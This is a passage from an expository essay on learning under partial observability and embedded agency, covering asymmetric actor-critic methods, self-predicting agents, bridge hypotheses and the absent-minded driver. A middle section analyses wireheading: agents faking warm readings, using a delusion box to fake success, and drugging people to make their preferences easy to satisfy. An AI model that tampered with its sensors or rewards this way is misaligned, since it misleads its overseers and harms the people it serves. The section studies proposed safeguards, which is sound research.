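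The best-performing expert was not always the best teacher. Song and colleagues trained experts with different amounts of motor noise, then distilled each into a student for a world with a noise level of 0.2. Some experts trained with noise above 0.2 produced better students than the expert trained at 0.2. This is probably because they act more similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses two states loses less. The effect disappeared when the world had no noise.

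Access to the state can also greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. Suppose the last *L* observations and actions always determine the state. A learner that can't see the state may need a number of samples that grows as |A|^L, which is about 10¹² for four actions and *L* = 20. As Song and colleagues explain, Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that distillation needs only a polynomial number of samples in such worlds. None of these results covers tasks like Tiger, where the agent must act to obtain information. Song and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

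### Letting only the critic see the state

A designer can also use the true state to train the agent without giving it anything to copy. In an *actor-critic* method, the actor is the agent's policy, and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring if the agent then follows its current policy. The actor makes an action more likely when the critic rates it above the average for that situation. The agent needs only the actor after training, so the critic can see the true state even if the actor can't, which makes the method *asymmetric*. *Partial Observability and Asymmetric Observability* (Lambrechts, 2025) lists successes of asymmetric methods in controlling fusion plasma, racing drones and playing the racing game Gran Turismo.

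Suppose the critic sees the environment state *s* and the agent state *z*, while the actor sees only *z*. The value that matters to the actor is then the average

Q(z, a) = Σₛ P(s | z) Q(s, z, a)

In the Tiger problem, the critic assigns a value of 10 to opening one door and −100 to opening the other. The actor can't tell which door is which, so it learns that opening either one immediately is worth −45 on average. This method can lead the agent to listen because it averages the values of the agent's own actions, whereas imitation averages the teacher's actions.

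The agent may have to learn this in stages. While it still opens doors at random, listening only loses it a point. But after it hears "left", opening the right-hand door yields −6.5 on average and opening the left-hand door yields −83.5, so it learns to open the right-hand door. Listening once and then opening a door now yields −7.5 on average, much better than the −45 from opening a door at random, so the agent begins to listen.

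### How a critic can learn the wrong values

Even if only the average matters, a critic that sees only the agent state may never learn the correct average. Lambrechts illustrates this with the *aliased Tiger* game, in which different situations look the same ("aliased"). *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives the full rules.

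The agent starts at the treasure door, at the tiger door or inside either room, with equal probability. The doors have labels, but both rooms are dark. At a door, the agent can enter or switch to the other door. Once inside, it can never leave. It earns 1 point per step in the treasure room and nothing in the tiger room. The agent state is the latest observation. Suppose the agent always enters, and γ = 0.9.

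| Observation | True value | Value the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure door | 9 | 4.5 |
| Tiger door | 0 | 4.5 |
| Dark | 5 | 5 |

The critic learns by adding the next reward to its own discounted estimate for the next observation. "Dark" is worth 10 in the treasure room and 0 in the tiger room, so its average value is 5. Both doors lead to "dark", so the critic values each at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

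These errors can mislead the actor. At the tiger door, the critic rates entering at 4.5 and swapping at 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, so the actor keeps entering the tiger room. The true values are 0 and 8.1. The label on the door gives the agent enough information to act well, but the critic can't tell the two rooms apart during training. If the critic can see the state, it learns values of 10 and 0 for the rooms, and so the correct values for the doors.

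Seeing the state alone isn't enough either. Suppose that in the original Tiger problem the tiger is on the left, and the agent waits until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, then opens the opposite door. If it has heard "left" twice, it is about to earn 10 points, and if it has heard "right" twice, it is about to lose 100. The state is the same in both cases, so a critic that sees only the state must give them the same value. Baisero and Amato proved in 2022 that such a critic generally misleads the actor, and that giving the critic the full history as well as the state solves the problem.

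In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) show that the critic doesn't need a separate record of the history, because the actor's memory and the state together determine the probabilities of everything that happens next. They trained a simulated drone with a camera to catch another drone within ten seconds, with 20 runs for each type of critic. The critic that shared the actor's memory learned faster than one with its own memory of the history. A critic given only the state did just as well in an open arena and only slightly worse when a wall could hide the other drone.

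With a fourth critic, which saw the state, the current observation and the previous action, the drone never learned to catch its target. Louette and colleagues take this as evidence that the critic needs memory. But the critic that saw only the state succeeded with even less information, so something else must have contributed to the failure.

Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the critic can use any extra signal that depends on the state without biasing the actor's updates. They also find that well-chosen partial signals can work as well as the full state, or better.

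### How much does access to the state help?

Lambrechts and colleagues compare limits on the error of two critics, one that sees only the agent state and one that also sees the environment state. Both limits include errors from finite data and from the critic's simplified form. The critic without the state has an additional term for aliasing, which depends on the distance between the belief based on the full history and the belief based on the agent state. If the critic looks one step ahead and this distance is always 0.5, the term is

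2/(1 − γ) × 0.5/(1 − γ)

or 100 for γ = 0.9, although no value can exceed 10 when rewards are at most 1. The comparison therefore identifies a source of error but doesn't predict its size. Lambrechts and colleagues also note that another error, in how well the actor's updates can fit the critic's values, may be larger when the critic sees the state.

*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) calculates the exact size of the effect in one case. An agent tries to keep a quantity near zero while a hidden force pushes it around, and is penalised for both deviations and effort. The best policy based only on the current reading has a 10.4% higher penalty than the best policy based on the full history. But an actor-critic learner whose critic receives only the current reading is drawn towards a policy with a penalty a further 35% higher.

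The hidden force keeps pushing the quantity away from zero as the agent pushes it back. Large deviations therefore seem to the critic to last however hard the agent pushes, and it greatly overestimates their cost. At the best policy, its estimate of how steeply costs rise is 15 times too high, so the actor learns to push back much too hard. A critic that also sees the hidden force would leave the actor at the best policy.

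Another solution, which doesn't require access to the state, is for the critic to wait longer before it relies on its own estimates. With an average lookahead of about ten steps, learning settles on a policy that is 33% worse than the best one based on the current reading. With about 80 steps, the policy is only 1.5% worse. Gözel found the same pattern in experiments with neural networks. Giving the networks the last 32 readings, enough to estimate the hidden force, made almost no difference.

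## What changes when the agent is part of the world it is learning about?

In most simulators, the program that chooses the agent's actions is not part of the simulated world. A simulated robot can fall over, but nothing in its world can damage its policy or slow its calculations. A real robot's computer is a physical object in the same room as the obstacles the robot has to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters in *Embedded Agency* to explain the difference. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect, and she is made of the same material as that world and is smaller than it.

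### Why the true world is missing from the agent's hypotheses

Alexei can learn as the Bayesian agent does because his list of candidate environments includes the true one. Emmy can't make such a list. An exact model of her world would have to include every detail of Emmy herself, which would take up all the room she has and leave none for the rest of the world.

The argument depends on what counts as a model, because a short description can specify a very large world. Demski and Garrabrant accept that Emmy might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions. But she couldn't work out all the consequences, since that would mean simulating the whole world, including herself. She needs those consequences to apply Bayes' rule, because she can't update the weight of the true world without knowing how probable it makes her latest percept.

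This limitation is separate from partial observability. AIXI, the Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, has unlimited memory and computing power, but it can't tell whether a tiger is behind a door without more percepts. An embedded agent that could see its entire world would be too small to store what it saw. A larger computer would not solve this, since it would also be part of the world.

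Some guarantees hold even when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. If a hypothesis *h* has prior weight w(h), the agent's total prediction loss in bits exceeds that of *h* by at most log₂(1/w(h)). But the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only the hypothesis that it lands heads 60% of the time and the hypothesis that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses, heads or tails typically leads by about ten, which makes the agent 98% sure of one hypothesis. Later tosses will eventually make it just as sure of the other, and it will keep switching between them forever.

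Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent's estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may also be wrong. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

Apart from size, another obstacle is that an embedded agent's model is part of the world, so other agents may respond to it or to the actions it leads to. For example, if builders read a surveyor's map of a road's future route and deliberately build the road somewhere else, no map can be correct, however detailed it is.

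### An agent built from the environment's own cells

Researchers often study small agents by imposing a limit, such as a fixed number of memory nodes. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the agent's place in the environment. Their *universal-local environment* is a collection of locations, each containing a symbol. It is universal because it can carry out any computation, and local because each location's next symbol depends only on the current symbols there and at a finite number of neighbours. The same rule applies at every location.

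In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the world is an infinite grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of the eight cells around it. To predict a cell two steps ahead, an observer needs to know the colours of the 24 surrounding cells. For *k* steps the number is (2k + 1)² − 1, or 440 for ten steps.

An embedded agent is a finite group of cells that works as an automaton. Some cells hold its input *x*, some its output *y* and some its internal state θ, which includes its memory and everything it has learned. The environment's own rule makes these cells carry out two functions:

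y = π(x, θ)

θ′ = u(x, θ)

One step of the agent may take *k* steps of the environment. The input must include every outside cell that could affect the agent's internal state during those steps. If a moving pattern is about to hit the agent's memory, for instance, the collision counts as a percept. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that under this condition the agent faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the state of the whole environment. The usual model of agent and environment can therefore describe an embedded agent, as long as the boundary between them is drawn so that the input meets this condition.

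An agent's size limits what it can do. An agent made of ten black or white cells has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible internal states, so if its input stays the same, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. A larger agent can produce more patterns of behaviour, but never all of them. Nor can an agent follow its world cell by cell, because it needs several cells to build a sensor and may need several steps of the environment to process one input.

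If the agent is too small to learn a permanently good policy, it may do better by continuing to adapt. To measure its capacity for this, Lewandowski and colleagues define *interactivity* as

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

where behaviour means the sequence of inputs and outputs. The first term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour over a given period. The second is the length of the shortest program that can do so when given the past behaviour. Doing the same thing forever has low interactivity because the first term is small. Random behaviour also has low interactivity, because knowing the past doesn't help and the two terms cancel. Repeating a block of 1,000 random bits has an interactivity of about 1,000, because a program needs about 1,000 bits to write out the block but only a few to copy it from the past.

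The last example suggests that this measure does not require learning, since an agent could replay a fixed recording. Lewandowski and colleagues also state that, apart from constants, an agent's interactivity can't exceed its capacity. Their proof assumes that the agent produces all of the behaviour, but the behaviour includes inputs from outside. If the surroundings kept sending the same million random bits, even a tiny agent would have an interactivity of about a million. The limit therefore seems to hold only if the agent generates its own inputs.

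Because these lengths are incomputable in general, the researchers use prediction errors instead. A predictor learns to forecast the agent's future behaviour. For each planned sequence of actions, they compare a frozen copy of the predictor with a copy that keeps learning:

score = Σ (frozen copy's error)² − Σ (learning copy's error)²

As a simplified example, suppose each action is a single number and the predictor forecasts the next action as *w* times the last one. At first *w* is 0 and the last action was 1. Each update halves the learning copy's last error. If the agent plays 1, 1, 1, the frozen copy is wrong by 1 each time, while the learning copy is wrong by 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The score is the difference between their total squared errors, 3 − 1.31 = 1.69. If the agent keeps playing 1, *w* approaches 1, both copies become accurate and the score falls to zero. Switching to −1, 1, −1 then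 gives a score of 12 − 5.25 = 6.75. To keep scoring, the agent therefore has to keep finding new patterns that its predictor can learn.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing this score does worse if it stops learning. If the predictor stops updating, the two copies are identical, so the score is zero by definition. If only the policy stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn to predict it.

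In the experiments, the agent saw only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network computed each action from the previous one, and training adjusted the network to raise the score over ten simulated steps. With a standard nonlinear network, the score collapsed and the actions showed no predictable structure. A linear network with several layers kept its score up by producing waves that changed over time. Widening this network helped slightly, and adding layers helped much more.

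The researchers attribute the second result to greater capacity. But a linear network with many layers can't represent anything that a single linear layer can't, so the extra layers probably helped by letting the policy change faster. The training method may partly explain the nonlinear network's failure. As the researchers note, training a four-layer network over ten simulated steps is like training one with 40 layers, which can be unstable. The experiment had no outside world, so it didn't test whether continual adaptation helps an agent cope with a world larger than itself.

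### One probability measure for the agent and its world

Lewandowski's automaton has a realistic size, but it doesn't need to have a model of itself. Meulemans and colleagues make self-prediction central in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The usual approach has one function for the environment, ν(e | h, a), and another for the policy, π(a | h). They combine the two into a *universe* λ, a single probability measure over the agent's whole sequence of actions and percepts. The agent considers many candidate universes, and ρ is their average, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. It updates these beliefs after each percept, and also after each of its own actions:

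w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

An ordinary Bayesian agent skips this step. It treats its action as a free choice that reveals nothing about the environment.

The difference matters when the environment contains similar agents. Suppose two agents play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each must cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. One agent thinks the other probably works the same way, and gives these weights to four universes.

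| Agent's action | Other's action | Weight | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.45 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.05 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.05 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.45 | 1 |

If the agent cooperates, the update raises the probability that the other cooperates to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, while defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An ordinary Bayesian agent leaves the probability at 0.5 whatever it does, so it values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2. In this game, an agent that treats its own action as evidence prefers to cooperate if it is more than 75% sure that the other will make the same choice.

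Choosing in this way is called *evidential decision theory*. Supporters of *causal decision theory* object that the agent's choice has no effect on the other agent, and that defecting earns an extra point whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an embedded agent's decision is an event within the universe, and that ignoring it as evidence about similar agents leads to worse predictions. A causal decision theorist could accept this and still deny that an agent has reason to cooperate just because its cooperating is evidence that the other agent will too.

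The result also depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly a prior links a policy with an environment by

log₂ [w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν))]

The link between policy and environment is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits, for the universe in which both agents cooperate. If the link is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. A prior that favours short programs tends to create such links. If one agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies takes little more than 1,000 bits, but describing two unrelated agents of that length takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that priors of this kind always link some policies and environments, and that the links can be arbitrarily strong.

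Self-prediction can also make planning easier. The agent can evaluate each possible next action by assuming that it will afterwards behave as ρ predicts, then take the best one, which may be better than the action it predicted. Over time, it learns to predict these improvements. Under additional assumptions, this one-step planning approaches optimal planning over an infinite future. Self-AIXI plans similarly but keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions.

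### When the agent knows what it will do

An agent that is certain what it will do has trouble evaluating its other options. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10 and is certain that it will take the $10. It then gives taking the $5 probability zero, so the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring ρ to give every possible sequence a positive probability, for example by including a universe in which everything happens at random.

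But the agent's estimate for an action it never takes then depends entirely on universes it considers unlikely. Suppose it usually takes the $5, and the few universes in which it takes the $10 are mostly ones where the $10 is worthless. It will keep taking the $5 and never discover its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any given deterministic policy, some prior keeps the agent following it in this way. Ordinary AIXI can also have a dogmatic prior, but here the agent may treat a change in its own habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

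Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar problem for an agent that reasons by logical proof. The agent takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more than taking the $10. With enough time to search, it proves that if it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It therefore takes the $5, which makes the statement about the $10 true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. This circular reasoning is valid by Löb's theorem, a result about systems that can reason about their own proofs.

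For its predictions to approach the truth, the self-predicting agent also needs its class of universes to include one that contains the agent. Its policy depends on the class, and adding that policy to the class may change which policy is best. The class of computable universes doesn't work, because an agent that plans optimally with a prior over all of them is not computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies this problem for a version of AIXI that predicts both actions and percepts.

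One solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. It answers at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach and construct an alternative, so that their agent can belong to its own class. But the agent is incomputable, and all the agents in a universe must share the same oracle. This solves self-reference for agents with unlimited computing power, which Emmy doesn't have.

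### Agents whose programs the world can rewrite

All these accounts of self-prediction assume that nothing can interfere with the agent's reasoning. Orseau and Ring dropped this assumption in 2012 with *space-time embedded intelligence*. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) explains that they wanted to avoid AIXI's assumptions of perfect memory, enormous computing resources and a program that can't change itself.

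In their framework, the environment runs the agent's program and produces the program for the next step. The new program may be the same, or it may have gained a memory, lost one or suffered damage. This gives a sequence of agents π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. If *u* measures how good such a sequence is, the best starting agent is the one that maximises

E[γ₁ u(π₁) + γ₂ u(π₁π₂) + γ₃ u(π₁π₂π₃) + …]

among all programs up to a certain length, where γ₁, γ₂ and so on are the weights of successive steps. The length limit applies only to the first program, so the agent may grow.

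Orseau and Ring's framework goes further than the single measure over actions and percepts, under which the agent predicts its own actions but the world can affect its calculations only through percepts. In their framework, the world can erase the agent's memory or replace its goal. Someone still has to choose the first program, using a probability distribution over everything the world might do to it. Demski and Garrabrant object that this person reasons about the world from outside, which an embedded agent can't do. The chosen program may be excellent without containing any model of the world, just as a forgetful agent can follow a plan that only its designer could have calculated. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* accepts that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but doubts that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because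 the framework assumes so little.

### Goals over percepts and goals over states

An agent's sensors are also part of the world, and the agent may be able to alter them. Whether it has an incentive to depends on its goal. A goal over percepts assigns a value to what the agent receives, such as a reward signal or a thermometer reading, while a goal over states assigns a value to the true condition of the world.

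Suppose a robot has to warm a cold room. It can turn on a heater, which works 80% of the time, or hold a match to its own thermometer.

| Action | Chance of a warm reading | Chance that the room is warm |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the heater | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Heat the thermometer | 1 | 0 |

The robot heats the thermometer if its goal is a warm reading, but turns on the heater if its goal is a warm room. It doesn't have to see the true state to pursue the second goal, because it can use its belief state to calculate the expected value Σ b(s) U(s), where b(s) is the probability it assigns to state *s* and U(s) is the value of that state. If the robot couldn't reach its thermometer, both goals would lead to the same action.

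Ring and Orseau studied this conflict with a *delusion box*, which *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes. The environment sends an observation, and the box changes it before it reaches the agent:

o = d(o_env)

The agent chooses the function *d* as part of its action. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent will set the box to give the maximum reward, because it can expect less reward from the real environment. They also argue that a goal-seeking agent will use the box to produce observations that show its goal achieved, and that a prediction-seeking agent will use it to make its observations easy to predict. *Model-based Utility Functions* notes that these arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs.

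The agent doesn't have to be sure the box exists for the search to be worthwhile. Suppose it can earn 0.6 points per step honestly and 1 point per step with the box. If the box doesn't exist, the agent loses one step's reward by looking for it. With γ = 0.9, the search is worthwhile if the agent gives the box a probability above about 13%. With γ = 0.99, 1.5% is enough, because the agent gives later rewards more weight.

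A knowledge-seeking agent, which values observations it couldn't have predicted, is an exception. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, Ring and Orseau argue that it won't consistently use the box if the box can't generate randomness, because the agent supplied the box's program and can predict its output. By the same reasoning, an agent that seeks interactivity might well use the box, because it wants patterns it can't yet predict but can learn. In Lewandowski's experiment, the agent already generated all of its own input.

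### Ways to protect the goal

One remedy is to change how the agent evaluates its plans. Demski and Garrabrant describe Dewey's 2011 proposal, the *observation-utility maximiser*. An ordinary reward-seeking agent predicts how much reward it will receive, so it benefits from taking control of the device that issues the reward. Dewey's agent predicts what will happen under each plan and scores the result with its current utility function. Changing that function would not raise a plan's score, so the agent has no reason to do it.

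This protects the utility function but not necessarily the sensors. If the robot's function simply counts warm readings, the robot will leave the function alone and still hold a match to the thermometer. The function would have to take the robot's actions into account and exclude warm readings that follow the robot heating the thermometer.

*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a more general solution. The agent first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the states of that model. This is difficult because the designer must specify the goal before the agent has learned the model. The designer's description of a warm room must match some part of whatever model the agent learns. A better model may not even contain the objects the designer had in mind, a problem Demski and Garrabrant call an *ontological crisis*. And if two models predict the same percepts under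 every course of action but disagree about whether the goal has been achieved, the agent can't use experience to choose between them and has to rely on its prior.

The designer could instead let the agent learn its goal from rewards. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an unknown utility function u* gives each state *s* an inner reward, which the agent doesn't see. It sees only

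r = dₛ(u*(s))

where dₛ represents any distortion by the sensors in that state. The agent treats the observed reward as evidence about u*, rather than as the thing to maximise. This alone isn't enough, because an agent that ignored the distortion could break its sensor, observe a reward of 1 and conclude that broken sensors are valuable. The proposal therefore also restricts the agent's actions through a condition on its beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list every forbidden way of tampering.

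In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns the value of a state from a signal it receives in that state, so a broken sensor there can make the state look better than it is. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proposed *decoupled* feedback, in which the agent also receives information about a state while it is in other states. If a broken sensor in one room gives that room's value as 1, but feedback received in several other rooms puts it at 0.2, the agent can discover the error. This works only if enough of the other reports are accurate.

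When an agent's goal is to satisfy people, their preferences become part of how its success is measured. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except more of the drug. An agent that has correctly learned to value what people want might give them the drug, because their new preferences would be easier to satisfy. The agent's sensors would work properly, and its beliefs about the state of the world could all be true.

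## Does a complete description of the world tell the agent what it will see next?

An agent could know every fact about the world's past and future and still not know what it will see next. Suppose a world contains two lamps and four robots. Both lamps start off. The left lamp switches every step, and the right lamp switches every two steps. Two robots watch each lamp. In each pair, one robot's sensor reads 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, and the other's does the reverse. The four robots therefore see 0101…, 1010…, 0011… and 1100….

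Suppose the agent is one of these robots and knows all of this, but doesn't know which robot it is. If it considers each possibility equally likely, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to its first percept being a 1. The first percept rules out two robots and the second rules out one more, after which the agent can predict every later percept. At the start, it lacked the two bits of information needed to pick out one robot from four.

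### Adding the observer to a theory of everything

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of all physics has the same gap. He represents the theory as a program *q* that generates the whole history of the world, *u*, as a string of bits. A second program, *s*, extracts from *u* the percepts *o* of one observer, such as a video camera. If U is a universal computer, then

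u = U(q)

o = U(s, u)

Many pairs of programs reproduce everything the observer has seen so far. Hutter's rule is to choose the pair with the smallest total length,

Length(q) + Length(s)

and let it run on to predict what the observer will see next.

To see why the length of *s* has to count, write the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another:

110111001011101111000…

A very short program can produce this string, which contains every finite sequence of bits, including the history of our universe if that history is finite. As a theory of everything, the string predicts nothing, because any record the observer might have appears in some places followed by a 0 and in others by a 1. It would be an excellent theory if judged by the length of *q* alone, but to pick out the right place, *s* has to be about as long as the record itself.

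Conventional physics has a longer *q* and a much shorter *s*. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about 20,000 characters, or 160,000 bits. About 3 × 10²² stars have existed in the visible universe, so specifying the Sun takes 75 bits. Specifying the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and specifying one person among seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, and a universe with a thousand times as many stars would add only ten more.

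If the observer's record is ten million bits long, locating it in the string of binary numbers takes roughly ten million bits, so physics is far better. If the record were only 10,000 bits long, the string would be better under Hutter's rule, because the record would be shorter than the laws of physics.

The same calculation applies to moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. Astronomers had to add 3 bits to say which planet they were on, but they got a much simpler account of how the planets move. The calculation also shows why a theory that includes every computable universe explains so little. To make predictions with it, the observer must specify the program for our own universe, which is as hard as finding an ordinary theory of physics.

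Hutter's estimate of 111 bits covers only the observer's location. It leaves out the results of chance events and the observer's powers of perception, although he lists both as parts of a complete theory. The rule for perception could be much longer than 111 bits, because it would have to locate, for instance, a person's optic nerve in a description of the world that mentions only particles and fields.

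### Bridges between a world model and percepts

A *bridge hypothesis* is a guess about this rule. It links something in the agent's model of the world, such as a lamp being on, to a percept, such as a 1. The agent gives each bridge hypothesis a probability and updates that probability along with its beliefs about the world.

The idea comes from work on *naturalised induction*, which asks how an agent can learn about a world that contains its own computations. In a series of essays on the problem, Rob Bensinger treats Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction behind AIXI, as the standard example of learning that keeps the agent separate from its world. AIXI needs no explicit bridge because each of its candidate environments is a program that outputs percepts. Any code for locating the agent and reading its sensors is part of that program, and the length of that code counts against the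 program as the length of *s* does in Hutter's rule.

A separate bridge can be useful when the agent's body changes. Suppose someone turns one of the robots from the left lamp to the right one. The hypothesis "I see a 1 when the left lamp is on" then fails, but "I see a 1 when the lamp in front of my sensor is on" still works. The robot can use the second hypothesis only if its model of the world includes its own sensor.

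Some readers of Bensinger discussed whether an agent could do without bridges. One suggested giving the agent an innate model of reality that already contains the bridging rules, and relating all later hypotheses to that model. The designer, rather than the agent, would then have to find the first bridge. Another reader argued that trying to remove bridges was a mistake, because any agent with a model of the physical world has to connect that model to what it perceives.

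### Starting from the observer

Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, takes the opposite approach and assumes no external world at all. His theory begins with an *observer state*, a string of bits that contains everything in an observer's memory and current observations, conscious or not. It then gives the chance

P(next observer state | current observer state)

and claims that nothing else about the world affects this chance.

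These chances are separate from the observer's own beliefs. An insect about to walk off the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it can't form beliefs about falling. Müller postulates that the chances follow algorithmic probability, so a possible next state is more likely the fewer bits it takes to describe, given the current one. AIXI's prior favours short descriptions in much the same way.

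An observer whose memory is full of regularities will therefore probably see them continue, because their continuation takes the fewest extra bits to describe. Müller proves that, in the long run, it will seem to observers that they live in an external world with simple, computable laws that may involve chance. In this theory the world is a consequence of the observer's experience, so nobody has to locate the observer in the world.

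The theory has unusual implications when an observer might have many copies. Some cosmological models predict huge numbers of *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance from random matter, have false memories of an ordinary life and soon fall apart. If nearly all observers with your memories were Boltzmann brains, counting them would lead you to expect to see something very strange next. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) says that you should never bet on being one, however many there are. He also claims that shutting down a computer simulation does not generally end the lives of those inside it.

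Nobody can test such claims directly. Müller proposes testing them indirectly, by checking whether the theory correctly predicts ordinary physics. If it did, we would have more reason to trust it about exotic cases. So far it predicts some general features of quantum theory, but *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) points out that it does not try to derive any known law of motion. The same paper objects that Müller's observer state looks like an outside scientist's description of an observer, with the scientist left out. The revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) says that the original described the theory too strongly, and calls the theory an active research programme rather than a settled solution.

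### The absent-minded driver

An agent can also lose track of its location by forgetting, and then its beliefs about where it is may depend on its own policy. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) illustrates this with a driver who has to get home at night. The road has two exits that look the same. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At each exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

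He can make a plan before he sets out, but it has to be the same for both exits. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at an exit. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, which has probability p(1 − p), and he drives past both exits with probability p². His expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Without randomness, the best he could do is always continue, for a payoff of 1.

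Now suppose he has adopted this plan and sees an exit. He always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second on two trips out of three. The odds are therefore 3 to 2 that this is the first exit, which gives it a probability of 0.6. If it is the first exit, a new probability *p* of continuing is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If it is the second, he can leave for 4 or continue for 1, which is worth 4 − 3p on average. The total is

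0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

When the driver sees an exit, his expected payoff is 1.6 if he keeps to p = 2/3, but it reaches its maximum of 1.8 at p = 1/3. He knew in advance that he would see an exit, and his preferences have not changed, yet he seems to have a reason to change his plan.

If he gives in to this reasoning at every exit and continues with probability 1/3, he earns only 1 on average. His belief would also be wrong, because a driver who continues a third of the time is at the first exit in three cases out of four. With that belief, he would prefer p = 1/2. The adjustments settle at p = 4/9, where his belief matches his policy and he no longer wants to change the policy. But he then earns 32/27, or about 1.19, less than the 1.33 he would have earned by keeping his original plan.

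### What does the driver control?

In Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the answer is that there is no inconsistency. A driver at one exit can decide what to do there, but he can't decide what he does at the other. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* works this out. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit whatever he does now. If this is the first exit, continuing is worth 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, and leaving is worth 0. If it is the second, continuing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 4. With a probability of 0.6 for the first exit, he gets

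continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

He is indifferent between leaving and continuing, so he has no reason to change his plan. A 2/3 chance of continuing is the only stable plan, because if he were more likely than that to continue at the other exit, he would prefer to leave at this one, and if he were less likely, he would prefer to continue.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a later survey of the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why a driver should think changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do in an identical situation later. The disagreement resembles the one between causal and evidential decision theory in the prisoner's dilemma, except that here the similar agent is the driver himself.

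The method of Aumann and colleagues can confirm the best plan but can't always find it. The online essay *The Absent-Minded Driver* points out that if the driver can't choose at random between leaving and continuing, neither choice passes their test, even though continuing is clearly the best plan. At each exit, the driver would rather do the opposite of what they expect to do at the other. In other problems, inferior plans can also pass the test.

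Piccione and Rubinstein describe other ways to arrive at a 2/3 probability of continuing. Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents, and chance decides which of them comes to an exit first. In their only symmetric equilibrium, each continues with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one always leaves and the other always continues. This gets them home half the time, for an average payoff of 2, which the driver can't achieve because he can't play two different roles. Halpern assumes the driver reconsiders his plan only at the first exit. That removes the conflict, but Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that a driver who can't tell the exits apart could reason this way.

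The simplest reply is that the driver should work out the best plan again and follow it. Arbital attributes this view to updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. This method gives the right answer without using the probability that the driver is at the first exit. Some readers of the online essay found that unsatisfying, since the driver surely has some belief about where he is.

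### Counting exits and counting trips

The driver can have such a belief and still misuse it. Suppose he takes into account that his policy affects both his payoff and his belief. If he continues with probability *p*, he is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + p), and his expected payoff at an exit is

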